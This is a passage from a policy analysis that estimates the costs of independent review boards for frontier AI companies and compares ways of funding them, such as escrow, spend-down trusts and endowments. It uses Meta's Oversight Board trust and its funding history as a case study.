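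Boards can also hire only so many reviewers quickly, however large their budgets. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised evaluation groups and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, more than 100 of them technical staff at the UK institute. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord funded a board with 12 technical staff, the boards would need 72 people, about a quarter of a workforce of 300. They would probably hire many of them from existing evaluators, so the total amount of review would grow by less than the budgets suggest.

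A board would also need outside specialists. A machine learning engineer can run a test of whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but it takes a biologist to write the test and judge the answers. Cybersecurity is similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects auditors to subcontract this kind of work for the next few years, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole review. According to the compliance paper, contracts with several firms cost more to set up, and a company's employees may become confused about who is responsible for what.

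Computing is the hardest cost to estimate. Evaluators pay for a model's use by the token, and a thorough test may involve thousands of long conversations or tasks, each repeated several times. The only published sum specifically for computing comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs its own tests of models. Its *Funders* page lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, dated July 2026 and labelled "Compute budget". The page doesn't specify how long the money should last or which tests it covers. Epoch AI also received $22.7 million for general support in October 2026 and may well spend some of it on computing.

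The cost of computing is also rising quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that the cost of running benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on frontier models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. The price of a given level of ability falls over time, but reviewers have to test each new frontier model, which tends to be more expensive to run and to produce far more text while working out an answer.

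METR uses some free tokens, so its $8.2 million budget understates the cost of its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors be given enough computing to run and repeat their tests, which suggests that its price estimates may leave out much of the computing cost.

The last two costs are secure facilities and legal advice, and neither has a published price. A reviewer who reads a developer's private documents is a small security risk. The compliance paper describes an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach sensitive data belonging to Capital One, a bank. Reviews may therefore require locked reading rooms, company-monitored laptops, background checks and records of every file reviewers open. If the reviewers work at the company's offices, the company pays much of this cost. Cheaper technical solutions aren't ready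 yet. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that keeps both the tests and the model private during an evaluation, but only on small systems that weren't in real use.

Lawyers have to negotiate the access agreement, decide what the board can publish, and handle disputes over confidential material. The company also has its own legal costs, its senior managers have to spend time negotiating the review, and its employees have to sit for interviews. The board's budget would not include these company costs, but a company that dislikes the review will notice them.

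### An illustrative budget

The following illustrative budget is for a board that has its own technical staff and oversees one company with four major model releases a year. The first column of costs uses assumed figures. The second uses AVERI's cost per person, because it is the best available figure for staff and includes overhead such as offices and administration.

| Item | Assumption | Assumed cost | With AVERI's cost per person |
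|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 12 people at $350,000 | $4.2m | $5.6m |
| Secretariat | 6 people at $200,000 | $1.2m | $2.8m |
| Members | 9 people at $100,000 | $0.9m | $0.9m |
| Computing | $1 million per release | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Biology and cyber specialists | $750,000 per release | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Legal advice and security | Same each year | $1.7m | $1.7m |
| **Total** | | **$15.0m** | **$18.0m** |

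The higher total probably overstates the staff costs a little. AVERI's figure already covers some legal and administrative spending, and a secretariat is likely to be cheaper per person than the staff of a research institute. But engineers who could work at an AI company may well cost more than the policy researchers AVERI employs. A reasonable estimate for the staff is $5.4 million to $8.4 million a year.

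Some of the other assumptions can be checked. The $4.2 million for technical staff comes to $1.05 million per release, close to what *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for a moderate audit. The $3 million for specialists would pay for two outside engagements per release, one in biology and one in cybersecurity, at $375,000 each, which is within the range for a limited audit. The members' pay matches the bottom of the range reported for Meta's Board. The $4 million for computing and the $1.7 million for legal advice and security have no source.

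Computing is the cost that matters most after the first year. Suppose that computing costs triple every year, the low end of the growth that Gundlach and colleagues report, and that everything else stays the same.

| Scenario | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed costs | $15m | $23m | $47m | $85m |
| AVERI's cost per person | $18m | $26m | $50m | $94m |
| AVERI's cost per person, with computing starting at $600,000 | $14.6m | $15.8m | $19.4m | about $50m |
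| AVERI's cost per person, with the company supplying all computing | $14m | $14m | $14m | $42m |

In the first scenario, computing is about a quarter of the budget in the first year and more than three-quarters in the third. The starting figure, which nobody can currently choose with much confidence, changes the three-year total by more than $40 million. Epoch AI's $600,000 is probably too low a starting point for a board that tests four models in depth before release, but it shows that a respected group can do some useful testing for much less than $4 million.

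The board could not plan for growth at the top of the reported range. If computing costs rose 18-fold each year from $4 million, the board would need $83 million in the second year and about $1.3 billion in the third. A sensible board would not ask for that much, and no company would pay it. The board would instead run fewer tests, choose cheaper ones, or give more attention to how the company makes decisions.

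Even tripling may therefore overstate future spending. Benchmark costs measure the price of running a fixed set of questions on the newest model, but an evaluator can often learn nearly as much from a well-chosen part of the set. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects automation and the reuse of earlier work to bring costs down over time, but warns that growing dangers may justify spending more on computing for audits, which could cancel out those savings.

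A fixed budget would still be a poor choice. If prices tripled every year, a board that received $4 million a year for computing could afford only a ninth as many tests in the third year as in the first, though its published reviews might look much the same.

The total cost also depends heavily on the number of releases. Technical staff, computing and specialists together cost $11.2 million in the assumed budget, or $2.8 million for each release, while the remaining $3.8 million is fixed. With eight releases a year, the total would be about $26 million if the technical staff grew in proportion. Counting releases may also miss some of the reviews a board needs to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends reviews after serious incidents and major training runs as well as launches, including reviews of models that a company uses only internally. Companies also update released models often, and nobody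 has settled how large an update must be before it needs a new review. A board with a budget for four releases would need some money in reserve for unplanned reviews.

A board could spend much less by hiring auditors instead of employing its own testers. Keeping the members, secretariat, legal advice and security from the assumed budget would cost $3.8 million. Four moderate audits at $1 million each would bring the total to $7.8 million, about half the original budget. This is probably a bit optimistic, since $1 million is the bottom of the estimate and the company may have to provide the computing. The board would also depend on a few auditors who may already work for the company. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that merely double-checks work the company has commissioned could add little value at a high cost.

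This cheaper board would need at least a few people who could tell a good audit from a bad one. Two technical staff at AVERI's cost per person would add about $0.9 million, for a total of $8.7 million. This seems a more realistic starting point for a company setting up its first board than a team of 12, who would also be hard to find.

Sharing a board between companies would save only a modest amount. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an outside board could work for several companies and benefit from economies of scale. If two companies with four releases each shared the board in the assumed budget, it would cost about $26 million, or $13 million each, instead of $15 million each for separate boards. The saving is only 13% because most of the money goes on testing particular models. It would be larger if the board could reuse its tests, which seems likely in fields such as biology, where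 good questions take a long time to write but can be used to test any company's model.

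## Choosing how the money is committed and sizing the fund

A company that accepts an estimate of $15 million for a board's first year must still decide how firmly to promise the money for later years. The company could lose patience with the board, run short of cash or go bankrupt, and a promise that survives one of these may not survive the others. Firmer promises also cost the company more, mainly because it loses the use of the money sooner.

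### Six ways to commit the money

For a board that costs a steady $15 million a year, the main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the money | If the company struggles or fails | What the company gives up at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-by-year funding | The company, at any budget round | The board is an easy cut, and bankruptcy ends the payments | $15m |
| Multi-year guarantee | The company, if it will risk a lawsuit | The company still owes the money in a downturn, but may never pay it after a bankruptcy | $15m, plus a debt for the later years |
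| Escrow for five years | The escrow agent, or the company if the terms let it dispute a payment | A downturn has no effect, but a bankruptcy may tie the money up | $71m |
| Spend-down fund for five years, in an irrevocable trust | The trustees | The money is safe unless the company was already insolvent when it paid | $71m |
| Perpetual endowment, in an irrevocable trust | The trustees | As for the spend-down fund, though the endowment's own investments can fall | $375m |
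| Gift of company shares | The trustees, once they hold the shares | The fund shrinks with the share price and may end up worthless | No cash, but a stake in the company |

Year-by-year funding costs the company the least because it can stop paying at any time. It can also stop without saying so. A finance department can approve the budget three months late, which is a serious problem for a board with no reserves.

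A multi-year guarantee makes the later payments a debt the company owes the board. If the company stopped paying, the board would have no income to fund a lawsuit, so a sensible guarantee would provide enough for legal costs at the start. The company would still owe the debt in a recession, but if it went bankrupt, the board would be one of many unsecured creditors, who often recover only a small part of what they are owed.

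In escrow, the company hands the money to a neutral agent, usually a bank, which releases it on agreed conditions. How well this protects the board depends almost entirely on how those conditions are worded. If the agent pays the board $3.75 million on the first day of each quarter, the company can't interfere. If the agent pays only after both sides confirm that the board has done its work, the company can freeze the money by disputing that it has, because agents normally hold disputed money until the parties agree or a court decides. The company may also keep a claim to whatever the agent hasn't yet released, and its creditors could pursue that claim if it went bankrupt.

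Meta first funded its Oversight Board through a spend-down fund in an irrevocable trust. In *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, Harris (2019) announced $130 million, which Meta, then called Facebook, expected to last about six years. The company's remaining influence over this kind of fund depends mostly on who chooses the trustees. Its creditors generally can't reach the money, but a US bankruptcy court can usually reverse a gift that the company made while insolvent in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. A company should fund its board while its own finances are healthy, and a board shouldn't rely heavily on a large gift from a company in financial trouble.

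A perpetual endowment has the same legal protection, but the board is funded by the investment returns, so its budget depends on the markets rather than on the company's fortunes. If a $375 million endowment lost a quarter of its value, the trustees' planned 4% annual spending would fall from $15 million to about $11 million.

A young company with valuable shares but little spare cash may prefer to give shares. This uses no cash, though it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. But the fund would lose value just when the company was struggling and most tempted to cut corners on safety. The board would also have a stake in the company's success, so a review that delayed a profitable launch could shrink the board's own budget. Anthropic's view that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess would rule this out. The trustees could solve both problems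 by selling the shares immediately, but shares in a private company are hard to sell, and the company often has a say in who buys them.

A company can also combine these arrangements, as BP did after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The *Trust Agreement* (2010) required BP to pay $3 billion in August 2010, another $2 billion by the end of that year, and $1.25 billion every quarter from 2011 to 2013, for a total of $20 billion. BP could pay early. An AI company could pay into a board's trust on a similar schedule. Money already paid would be as safe as any other money in the trust, but the remaining instalments would be only as reliable as the company, so a careful board would ask for a bank guarantee to cover them.

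### Why an oversight board needs an unusual kind of trust

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, the people for whom the trustee looks after the property, and they can go to court if the trustee wastes the money. *Independence With a Purpose*, by Thomas, Duda and Maurer, three lawyers at a Delaware firm, explains that courts historically refused to uphold a trust without beneficiaries because nobody could enforce it. Courts made a few exceptions when the trustee was willing to carry out the wishes of the person who created the trust anyway. Most of these trusts were for tending graves, caring for animals or saying masses, though a 1934 English case concerned money to support fox hunting.

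A trust that funds an oversight board has no obvious beneficiaries. It pays the board's members but doesn't exist for their benefit. It is meant to help the company's users or the general public, and Thomas and colleagues think a trust couldn't treat all of Facebook's users as beneficiaries. A charitable trust doesn't need named beneficiaries, but its purpose has to be something like religion, education, science or art, and they don't think hearing appeals against a social network's decisions would count. A board that tested AI models and published its methods might have a better claim to a scientific purpose, though it would be awkward to call it charity when a company pays for reviews of its own products.

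Delaware offers a third option, the non-charitable purpose trust, which carries out a stated purpose rather than benefiting particular people. The purpose can be almost anything that is "not impossible of attainment". In Meta's trust agreement, for example, it is independent review of decisions about content on online platforms. In place of beneficiaries, the law provides for an enforcer, whose job is to take the trustees to court if they misuse the money.

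The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* strengthened the enforcer's position in August 2025, and it also covers existing trusts. The Court of Chancery, the state's main court for trust and company disputes, can appoint an enforcer if the trust agreement doesn't name one or the last one can no longer serve. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, an enforcer has a legal duty to act in the interests of the trust's purpose, and people don't become beneficiaries just by receiving payments from the trust. A board member would therefore not gain a claim on the rest of the fund by receiving a salary.

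Many of these protections are defaults that the trust agreement can change. For example, the agreement can give the enforcer the sole right to sue, and a company that also chose the enforcer could pick somebody who would never do so. Without such a clause, people can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer only if their interest in the trust's purpose goes beyond the general public's. A member of the board would probably qualify, but a worried citizen probably wouldn't.

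The enforcer also matters if anyone tries to change the trust's purpose. Under the Delaware rule in Justia's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), nobody may alter or remove the purpose except by set procedures, including modification by written consent. Since the 2025 act, any enforcer in office has to consent or confirm in writing that they don't object. The law firm Morris Nichols welcomes this in its *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) because the parties can settle matters without the time and expense of going to court. But a judge may never examine the change, so an enforcer who is close to the company would be a weak safeguard.

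A board would want the agreement to name an enforcer the company can't remove, and a successor in case the post falls vacant. According to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a Delaware law signed in July 2026 lets a trust's beneficiaries fill certain vacancies, including the enforcer's. That may not help a purpose trust, which typically has no beneficiaries and would presumably have to rely on its own terms or on the Court of Chancery.

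Other states also allow purpose trusts but often limit how long they last. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that 35 states had adopted in some form when Thomas and colleagues wrote, allows them for only 21 years. In Pennsylvania, nobody can enforce one for longer than that, according to Counsel Stack's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*. This limit would matter for a perpetual endowment but not for a fund designed to last five or ten years. Thomas and colleagues add that under the model law a court might strike down a reasonable trust because it held too much money for its purpose. Delaware has no time limit and lets the settlor decide the amount. The three lawyers favour Delaware's approach, which is unsurprising because they practise there and thank staff at Brown Brothers Harriman, whose Delaware trust company was the first corporate trustee of Meta's trust.

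### Calculating the size of the fund

The size of a perpetual endowment depends on the budget and the real spending rate, the share of the fund that the trustees can spend each year without shrinking it after inflation:

Fund = B ÷ r

Here B is the annual budget and r is the real spending rate. A board that costs $15 million a year would need $15 million ÷ 0.04 = $375 million at 4%, $500 million at 3%, or $300 million at 5%. If the trustees planned on 4% but earned only 2% after inflation, and kept spending $15 million a year, the $375 million would last 35 years.

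A spend-down fund can be much smaller because the trustees use up the original sum as well as the returns:

Fund = B × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Here r is the return after inflation, n is the number of years, and each payment comes at the end of the year. The formula adds up what the company has to set aside today for each payment. At a 2% return, a $15 million payment one year from now requires $14.7 million today, and interest supplies the rest. The next four payments require $14.4 million, $14.1 million, $13.9 million and $13.6 million. The total is about $71 million for five years and would be about $135 million for ten.

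Assuming a lower return is reasonable for the shorter funds, because a fund that must spend all its money within five years has no time to recover from a market crash and should mostly hold safe bonds. The return also matters much less for these funds. If the five-year fund earned nothing after inflation, it would need $75 million instead of $71 million.

These sums are larger than the real cost to a company of paying $15 million a year, because the company could otherwise have invested the money in its own business. Suppose that investment would earn 10% a year after inflation.

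| Length of commitment | Paid into a fund today | Value today of paying $15m each year instead | Extra cost of committing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | $71m | $57m | $14m |
| Ten years | $135m | $92m | $43m |
| Forever | $375m | $150m | $225m |

The last column shows roughly what the company pays for giving up its power to stop the funding. For five years this is a little under $3 million a year, which seems a modest price for protecting the board. An endowment is much harder to justify to shareholders, particularly at a fast-growing company that could earn more than 10% on the money.

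### When the costs don't stay level

All of these figures are based on a board budget that rises only with inflation. If computing costs tripled every year, as in the earlier projection, the five-year fund of $71 million would run out in its third year.

| Year | Fund at the start | Return at 2% | Cost | Fund at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70.7m | $1.4m | $15m | $57.1m |
| 2 | $57.1m | $1.1m | $23m | $35.3m |
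| 3 | $35.3m | $0.7m | $47m | $11.0m short |

The money would cover about nine months of the third year. The board would look well funded for most of this period. After the first year, it would still have $57 million, nearly four times what it had spent that year.

If the whole budget grows at a steady rate g above inflation, the company can allow for it in advance:

Fund = B × (1 − ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))^n) ÷ (r − g)

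If the budget grew 10% a year and the fund returned 2%, five years of funding would take $86 million, instead of $71 million for a flat budget. Faster growth soon makes a fixed fund impractical. If computing costs tripled every year for five years and nothing else changed, the company would have to put in about $494 million, more than the $375 million needed for a perpetual endowment with a flat budget. Growth affects endowments even more. The endowment needed for a growing budget is B ÷ (r − g), where B is the first year's budget, r is the rate of return and g is the budget's growth rate. Growth of only 2% a year would double the required endowment to $750 million, and no endowment could keep up with costs that grew as fast as its returns.

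Assuming that costs will triple every year may well be too pessimistic, but costs are so uncertain that a company that tries to set the whole sum in advance will probably either pay far too much or leave its board underfunded.

### Indexing, refilling and closing down

One remedy is to put money for the predictable costs in a trust and have the company pay for computing each year, with the payment tied to an index. In the assumed budget, staff, members, specialists, legal advice and security cost $11 million a year, so a fund of about $52 million would cover five years. The computing payment would start at $4 million a year and rise with the index. If the company stopped paying it, the board couldn't run many tests, but its staff would still have jobs and could explain publicly why testing had been cut back.

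Consumer prices would be a poor index for the board's budget because they rise only a few percent a year. A better one might be the cost of running a fixed set of tests on the company's newest model, though the company sets its own prices and could distort the index. Someone would also have to decide when the tests were out of date. Alternatively, the company could commit a fixed share of its research spending. If it spent $5 billion, a 0.3% share would be $15 million, and the board's budget would grow with the work it has to review. The company would have to use an audited figure, because otherwise it could cut the board's money by moving research costs under another heading. It would also need to agree to a minimum, since research spending falls in a bad year while the models already in use still need review.

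A refilling rule deals directly with forecasting errors. The company promises that if the board's runway drops below two years, it will pay in enough to restore two years. Whether the company must pay, and how much, depends on how the parties measure the runway. In the example above, the fund holds $35.3 million after the second year, in which the board spent $23 million. That is just over 18 months of runway at the past year's spending, but only nine months at the next year's budget of $47 million. A rule that required a refill at 18 months, measured by past spending, would narrowly fail to take effect, and the board would run out of money the following year. Under the two-year rule, measured by the coming budget, the company would owe about $59 million.

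Companies already accept duties of this kind when their own people benefit. Law Insider's *Terms of the trust Sample Clauses* includes a clause requiring American Pacific to keep funding a trust that covers legal expenses for a person it has promised to protect. The company can't revoke the trust without that person's written consent, and the trustee has to advance expenses within ten business days.

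A duty to refill the fund is still only a promise, and the trustees might have to sue to enforce it. But they would be in a much better position than a board with an ordinary multi-year guarantee, because they would have money in hand during the lawsuit.

The company would reasonably object that a board that wrote its own budget could charge it any amount. Capping the budget's growth at 50% a year would help. The budget would then reach about $34 million in the third year, and the company would owe no more than about $198 million over five years. The board would get less than the $47 million it wanted, but it would know this two years ahead and could plan its tests accordingly.

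The opposite approach is to forbid top-ups. The Native American Agriculture Fund (2025) holds money from the settlement of a lawsuit against the US government, and its trust agreement bars contributions from any other source. A company that bound itself in this way could not use the prospect of future gifts to influence the board. This could suit a body with predictable costs, but a board that tests frontier models would have to work within the first estimate of its costs.

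Whatever the rule, the trustees should keep a wind-down reserve that they can't spend on ordinary work. A reserve covering six months of the assumed fixed costs would be $5.5 million and would pay for severance, unfinished reviews and a final report. It would also help the board keep its staff during a funding dispute, because people are less likely to leave if they know their last few months' pay is secure.

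The trust agreement also has to say where any leftover money goes. Delaware leaves this to the settlor. In Wyoming, property that the trust doesn't need goes back to the settlor by default, according to FindLaw's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* (2024). That would be a bad rule for an oversight board, because the company, as settlor, would get back the money for any review the board didn't carry out. Sending the money to another evaluator would be better.

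### A board that nobody can defund

A board with ten years of guaranteed money could meet less often, hire friends or spend its time on subjects its members enjoy, and the company couldn't stop it by threatening to withhold funds. Organisations sometimes have good reasons to control people through budgets, and a finance director who cut off a useless board would be doing the job properly. Trust law doesn't help much. An enforcer can sue trustees who spend money outside the trust's purpose, but funding a board that publishes a few timid opinions a year is still within that purpose.

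If the company keeps this control, outsiders can't tell why it has used it. The company would probably give the same explanation whether it cut the budget of a lazy board or an inconvenient one. It may not even be sure of its own motives, since a board that keeps finding problems is easy to see as unhelpful. So someone outside the company has to judge the board's work.

An outside audit is the simplest way to do this. An ordinary financial audit would catch inflated expenses but not weak reviews, so the trustees would also need experts to review a random sample of the board's cases, as technicians in Gujarat did when they repeated a fifth of the pollution auditors' readings. The experts could check whether the board had read the files and run the tests it described, and whether it had avoided difficult subjects, though they couldn't prove that a judgement was wrong. If this cost the same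 as a limited audit of an AI company, $300,000 to $600,000, it would take 2% to 4% of a $15 million budget.

A sunset review goes further, because the board closes after a set number of years unless the reviewers recommend keeping it. A spend-down fund has a closing date built in. The risk is that members will try to please whoever decides on renewal. Meta's practice of deciding later funding from the trust's annual reports has this weakness. The pressure would be weaker if an outside panel made the decision while the board still had two years of money left, and if members couldn't serve beyond the renewal date. Permanent staff would still have their jobs at stake.

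The company could also list in advance the circumstances in which it may stop paying. These should be events that an outsider could verify, such as a failure to publish accounts, a year without a single completed review, or a court finding of fraud. A condition that the board must "add value" or "work constructively" would give the company back the leverage it was supposed to have given up. But precise conditions won't cover every way a board can go wrong, so the company may have to fund a mediocre board until the money runs out.

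That is tolerable for a $71 million commitment over five years. It is much harder to accept for a $375 million endowment, which could keep funding a bad board, or a form of review that AI developers had outgrown, long after everyone involved had left. A company that wanted to make a permanent commitment could endow only the board's core, meaning its members, secretariat, legal advice and security. These cost $3.8 million a year in the assumed budget, and a $95 million endowment would pay for them indefinitely at 4%. Testing would still need new money every few years, and the company could underfund it, but the board could object without risking its own core funding.

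## Meta's Oversight Board trust: its terms and its record, 2019 to 2026

Meta put a spend-down fund in an irrevocable trust and kept the right to decide on any later top-up. The company, then called Facebook, signed the trust agreement on 16 October 2019, and the parties have amended it six times since. The Oversight Board publishes the version of 22 December 2025. A few months later, journalists reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding heavily, which an irrevocable trust might seem to prevent.

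### What Meta gave up

Meta can't take back money it has paid into the trust, because neither it nor any later contributor can revoke the trust or keep any interest in the property it hands over. The trust continues indefinitely, to the extent Delaware law allows. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, any money left goes to one or more organisations that protect free expression, which Meta and the individual trustees choose together.

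Meta also has no say in ordinary spending. The six individual trustees manage the trust's small company, and as managers a majority of them can direct the corporate trustee to send the company money for any purpose listed in its operating agreement. For any other purpose, they can only request money as managers and then decide on the request as trustees. As trustees they have a legal duty to the trust's purpose, so they would be taking a risk if they approved something unrelated to it. The trustees need Meta's consent for a long list of actions, but paying for the Board's work isn't on it, so Meta couldn't block the Board's payroll after a ruling that embarrassed it.

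Meta still has the right to take any asset out of the trust at any time if it puts in other property of equal value. The purpose is to make Meta the owner of the trust's assets for income tax, so that Meta pays the tax on the trust's investment income. Meta has waived any right to reimbursement from the trust, which leaves more money for the Board. The individual trustees decide whether the two values match, and can hire an appraiser at the trust's expense. Under the Oversight Board's original 2019 agreement, the corporate trustee made that decision.

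A swap of equal value could still harm the trust later. Meta could take out cash and put in its own shares, and the corporate trustee can't sell the trust's property without Meta's consent, unless Meta has already given general consent. The Board's budget would then depend on Meta's share price. Nothing in the clause prevents this, though there is no sign that Meta has ever done it.

### What Meta kept

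Meta has almost no duty to give the trust more money. The one exception is that Meta must pay the insurance premiums for the managers of the trust's small company if the trust can't afford them. Under the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), even this duty applied only while the corporate trustee was also standing in as the individual trustee, a temporary arrangement from the trust's first months. The trustees can send Meta a financial report and recommend a sum, but Meta "may or may not follow" the recommendation.

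Meta also controls who the trustees are. It fills any vacancy among the six individual trustees, though it can't appoint a sitting Board member, and it must act if the number falls below three. It picks the trustees' chair, whose vote settles ties. It can remove a trustee if anyone files a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing them of gross negligence, willful misconduct or certain crimes, even without a finding against them. Each trustee receives $200,000 a year and the chair $220,000, adjusted for inflation since 2019, so a trustee who wants to keep the post has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

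The trustees need Meta's consent to:

- amend the agreement, or change the Board's charter (which also takes a majority of the Board's members)
- adopt a new investment plan
- form a new company, or reorganise the existing one
- move money to another trust, even one with the same purpose
- move the trust to another state or country.

Some of these vetoes do little harm. If Meta rejects an investment plan, the corporate trustee keeps using the last one Meta and the trustees approved, so Meta can't freeze the fund that way. But together, the vetoes mean the trustees can spend the money on the Board more or less as they like but can't take it anywhere else.

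Meta knows to within about a month how long the Board's money will last, because the corporate trustee has to send it financial statements by the third day of each month. The corporate trustee also needs Meta's consent to choose the auditor. It may publish the statements after Meta has accepted them but doesn't have to, so outsiders have to work this out from press releases.

Meta has decent reasons for some of this. As a listed company, it has to report its finances to regulators, and it would be odd for it to hand over $130 million and ask for no accounts. Somebody also has to watch the trustees, who are liable only for bad faith or reckless indifference to the trust's purpose, proven by clear and convincing evidence. A purpose trust is supposed to have an enforcer to do that, but the agreement mentions one only in passing, in the liability clause, and doesn't name anyone. That leaves Meta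 as the only outsider with much practical power over the trustees.

### A longer period for replacing trustees

Meta's strongest power is to direct an individual trustee to resign "with or without cause". It can do this only during certain periods, which the 2025 amendments lengthened.

A trustee serves a first term of two years and then any number of three-year terms. Under the Oversight Board Trust's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020), Meta had six months around the end of a term to direct a trustee to resign. The 2023 text is the same. The December 2025 text gives Meta the last six months of each term and also a period at the start of the next one. The published agreement gives the length of that second period as "sixtwelve (612) months", evidently because someone replaced "six (6)" with "twelve (12)" without deleting the old number. This suggests that the June 2025 restatement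 allowed six months and the December amendment doubled it.

| Version | When Meta can direct a trustee to resign without cause | Share of a three-year term |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2023 | About six months around the end of each term | One-sixth |
| June 2025 (inferred from the misprint) | The last six months of a term and the first six of the next | One-third |
| December 2025 | The last six months of a term and the first twelve of the next | One-half |

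If a trustee began a three-year term in January 2026, Meta could dismiss them during 2026 or the second half of 2028, but not from January 2027 to June 2028. If the six trustees' terms were spread evenly, Meta could dismiss about three of them at any given time.

Meta's page of facts about the Board correctly states that Meta can't fire Board members, but the trustees can. The managers of the trust's company can end a member's contract or decide not to renew it, as long as the individual trustees agree. Over a few years, Meta could replace enough trustees to get a majority willing to remove awkward members. This would be slow and rather public, and there is no evidence that Meta has tried it. The six people who signed the August 2023 amendment were still the trustees in June 2025.

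The trustees had to approve the longer period, because Meta can consent to an amendment but can't make one. In the June 2025 restatement, all six recorded that they thought it necessary or advisable for the trust's purpose. They didn't explain how making trustees easier to remove would serve that purpose. The 2025 text also gave them powers that the corporate trustee used to hold, such as recommending how much money Meta should add, so they may have accepted the change in exchange. Or they may have felt unable to refuse the only company that funds them.

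### What Meta has paid

The first two of Meta's four known funding commitments to the Board are cumulative, totaling $280 million. In July 2022 the Oversight Board announced that Meta would contribute $150 million to the trust "in addition to" the $130 million it committed in 2019. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) describes the new money as a three-year commitment.

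Accounts differ on how much Meta committed in 2024. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Meta made "a contribution of $30 million" to keep the Board funded through 2027. But Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), citing a Board blog post, reports a commitment of at least $30 million "allocated annually" over three years, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives the same figure. The difference is at least $60 million. The Board didn't disclose the size of the 2026 top-up, so the $13 million figure comes from press reports.

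| Announced | Commitment | Total if the 2024 sum was a single payment | Total if Meta owed it every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130m, expected to last about six years | $130m | $130m |
| 2022 | $150m over three years | $280m | $280m |
| 2024 | $30m, or $30m a year for three years | $310m | $370m |
| May 2026 | $13m, according to press reports | $323m | $383m |

Both accounts of the 2024 money could be true if "allocated" refers to what the trust would spend each year rather than what Meta would pay in. Spending $30 million a year from 2025 to 2027 would take $90 million. If Meta added $30 million, the other $60 million must already have been in the trust, which would mean the Board had spent about $220 million of its first $280 million by the end of 2024. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* cites a report by the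 news site TheWrap that Meta had put over $200 million into the Board by the spring of 2025. That figure is consistent with this explanation, but it is loose enough to fit several others.

On this account the Board spent around $44 million a year between 2020 and 2024, ignoring investment income. The $20 million a year that Schuett and colleagues recorded in 2023 probably reflects the original plan, since $130 million over six years comes to about $22 million a year. The Board cost about twice that, so Meta greatly underestimated the size of the fund even though it knew exactly what kind of work it wanted done.

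Whichever total is right, Meta's commitments have been shrinking, from $50 million a year in the 2022 commitment to $30 million a year in the 2024 one. At the 2024 rate, the $13 million Meta added in 2026 would last just over five months.

### How Meta could cut an irrevocable fund

In April 2026, Platformer reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff were preparing for "another round" of layoffs, and Meta and the Board were negotiating a compromise that could let the Board's work continue in some form.

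If Meta had paid everything it promised in 2024 into the trust, it couldn't have cut anything. There are two likely explanations.

Meta may have been paying in instalments. If so, it could have reduced any instalment it hadn't yet paid, because that money wasn't in the trust. If it had been paying more than $30 million a year, it could have cut the payment to $30 million and still kept its public promise. If it had paid less than that, the trustees would have struggled to enforce the promise in court, because the trust agreement frees everyone from any duty to add money. They would have needed a separate contract with Meta.

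Alternatively, the trust may have had the money, and the trustees may have cut the Board's budget because Meta had told them not to expect much more. With $60 million left and nothing else coming, trustees could spend $30 million a year for two years or $20 million a year for three. Choosing the longer period would be sensible, but the staff would see it as a cut by Meta.

The record fits instalments slightly better. Platformer's sources described separate reductions for 2026, 2027 and 2028, which suggests yearly payments. In Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, also from April, a Meta spokesperson pointed to earlier reports that the company had committed to funding the Board through 2028, and said that "nothing has changed". The next month Carozza announced additional money to secure the Board's operations through 2028, which would have been unnecessary if the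 trust had already held enough for that year.

So part of the 2028 money was probably only a promise in April. Particle News' *Meta provides extra funding to Oversight Board to secure operations through 2028*, an automated summary of other outlets' reports, says Meta appeared to have transferred only part of the 2028 funds. This is weak evidence on its own because the summary doesn't identify the original report, but it supports the same conclusion. The $13 million is new cash in the trust, but it may not be a new commitment. heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* treats it as paying for one more year.

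The trust was still useful because a company that loses interest in a board with yearly funding can close it within months. Meta had lost some interest by 2025 at the latest, but the Board still expects to be working in 2028.

### The Board's record against Meta

By July 2022 the Board had received more than a million appeals from users and made 25 binding decisions, fewer than one for every 40,000 appeals. The Board picks its cases, so the share in which it overturns Meta is a poor measure of its independence. A timid board could take only cases where Meta had made an obvious mistake and overturn Meta in every one.

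The Board's policy recommendations, of which it had made 118 by July 2022, are only slightly more informative. According to MediaPost, Meta has followed some of the Board's opinions on AI, and agreed in 2024 to change how it labels AI-generated content. That could mean the Board is persuasive, or that it asked for things Meta was willing to do anyway.

A case in which Meta had a lot at stake is more informative. In May 2022, Meta withdrew its request for the Board's advice on moderating posts about Russia's war in Ukraine. The Board called the withdrawal "disappointing". Two months later Meta announced the $150 million, so the complaint evidently didn't reduce the Board's funding. But Meta had shown that it could keep a subject away from the Board without cutting its budget.

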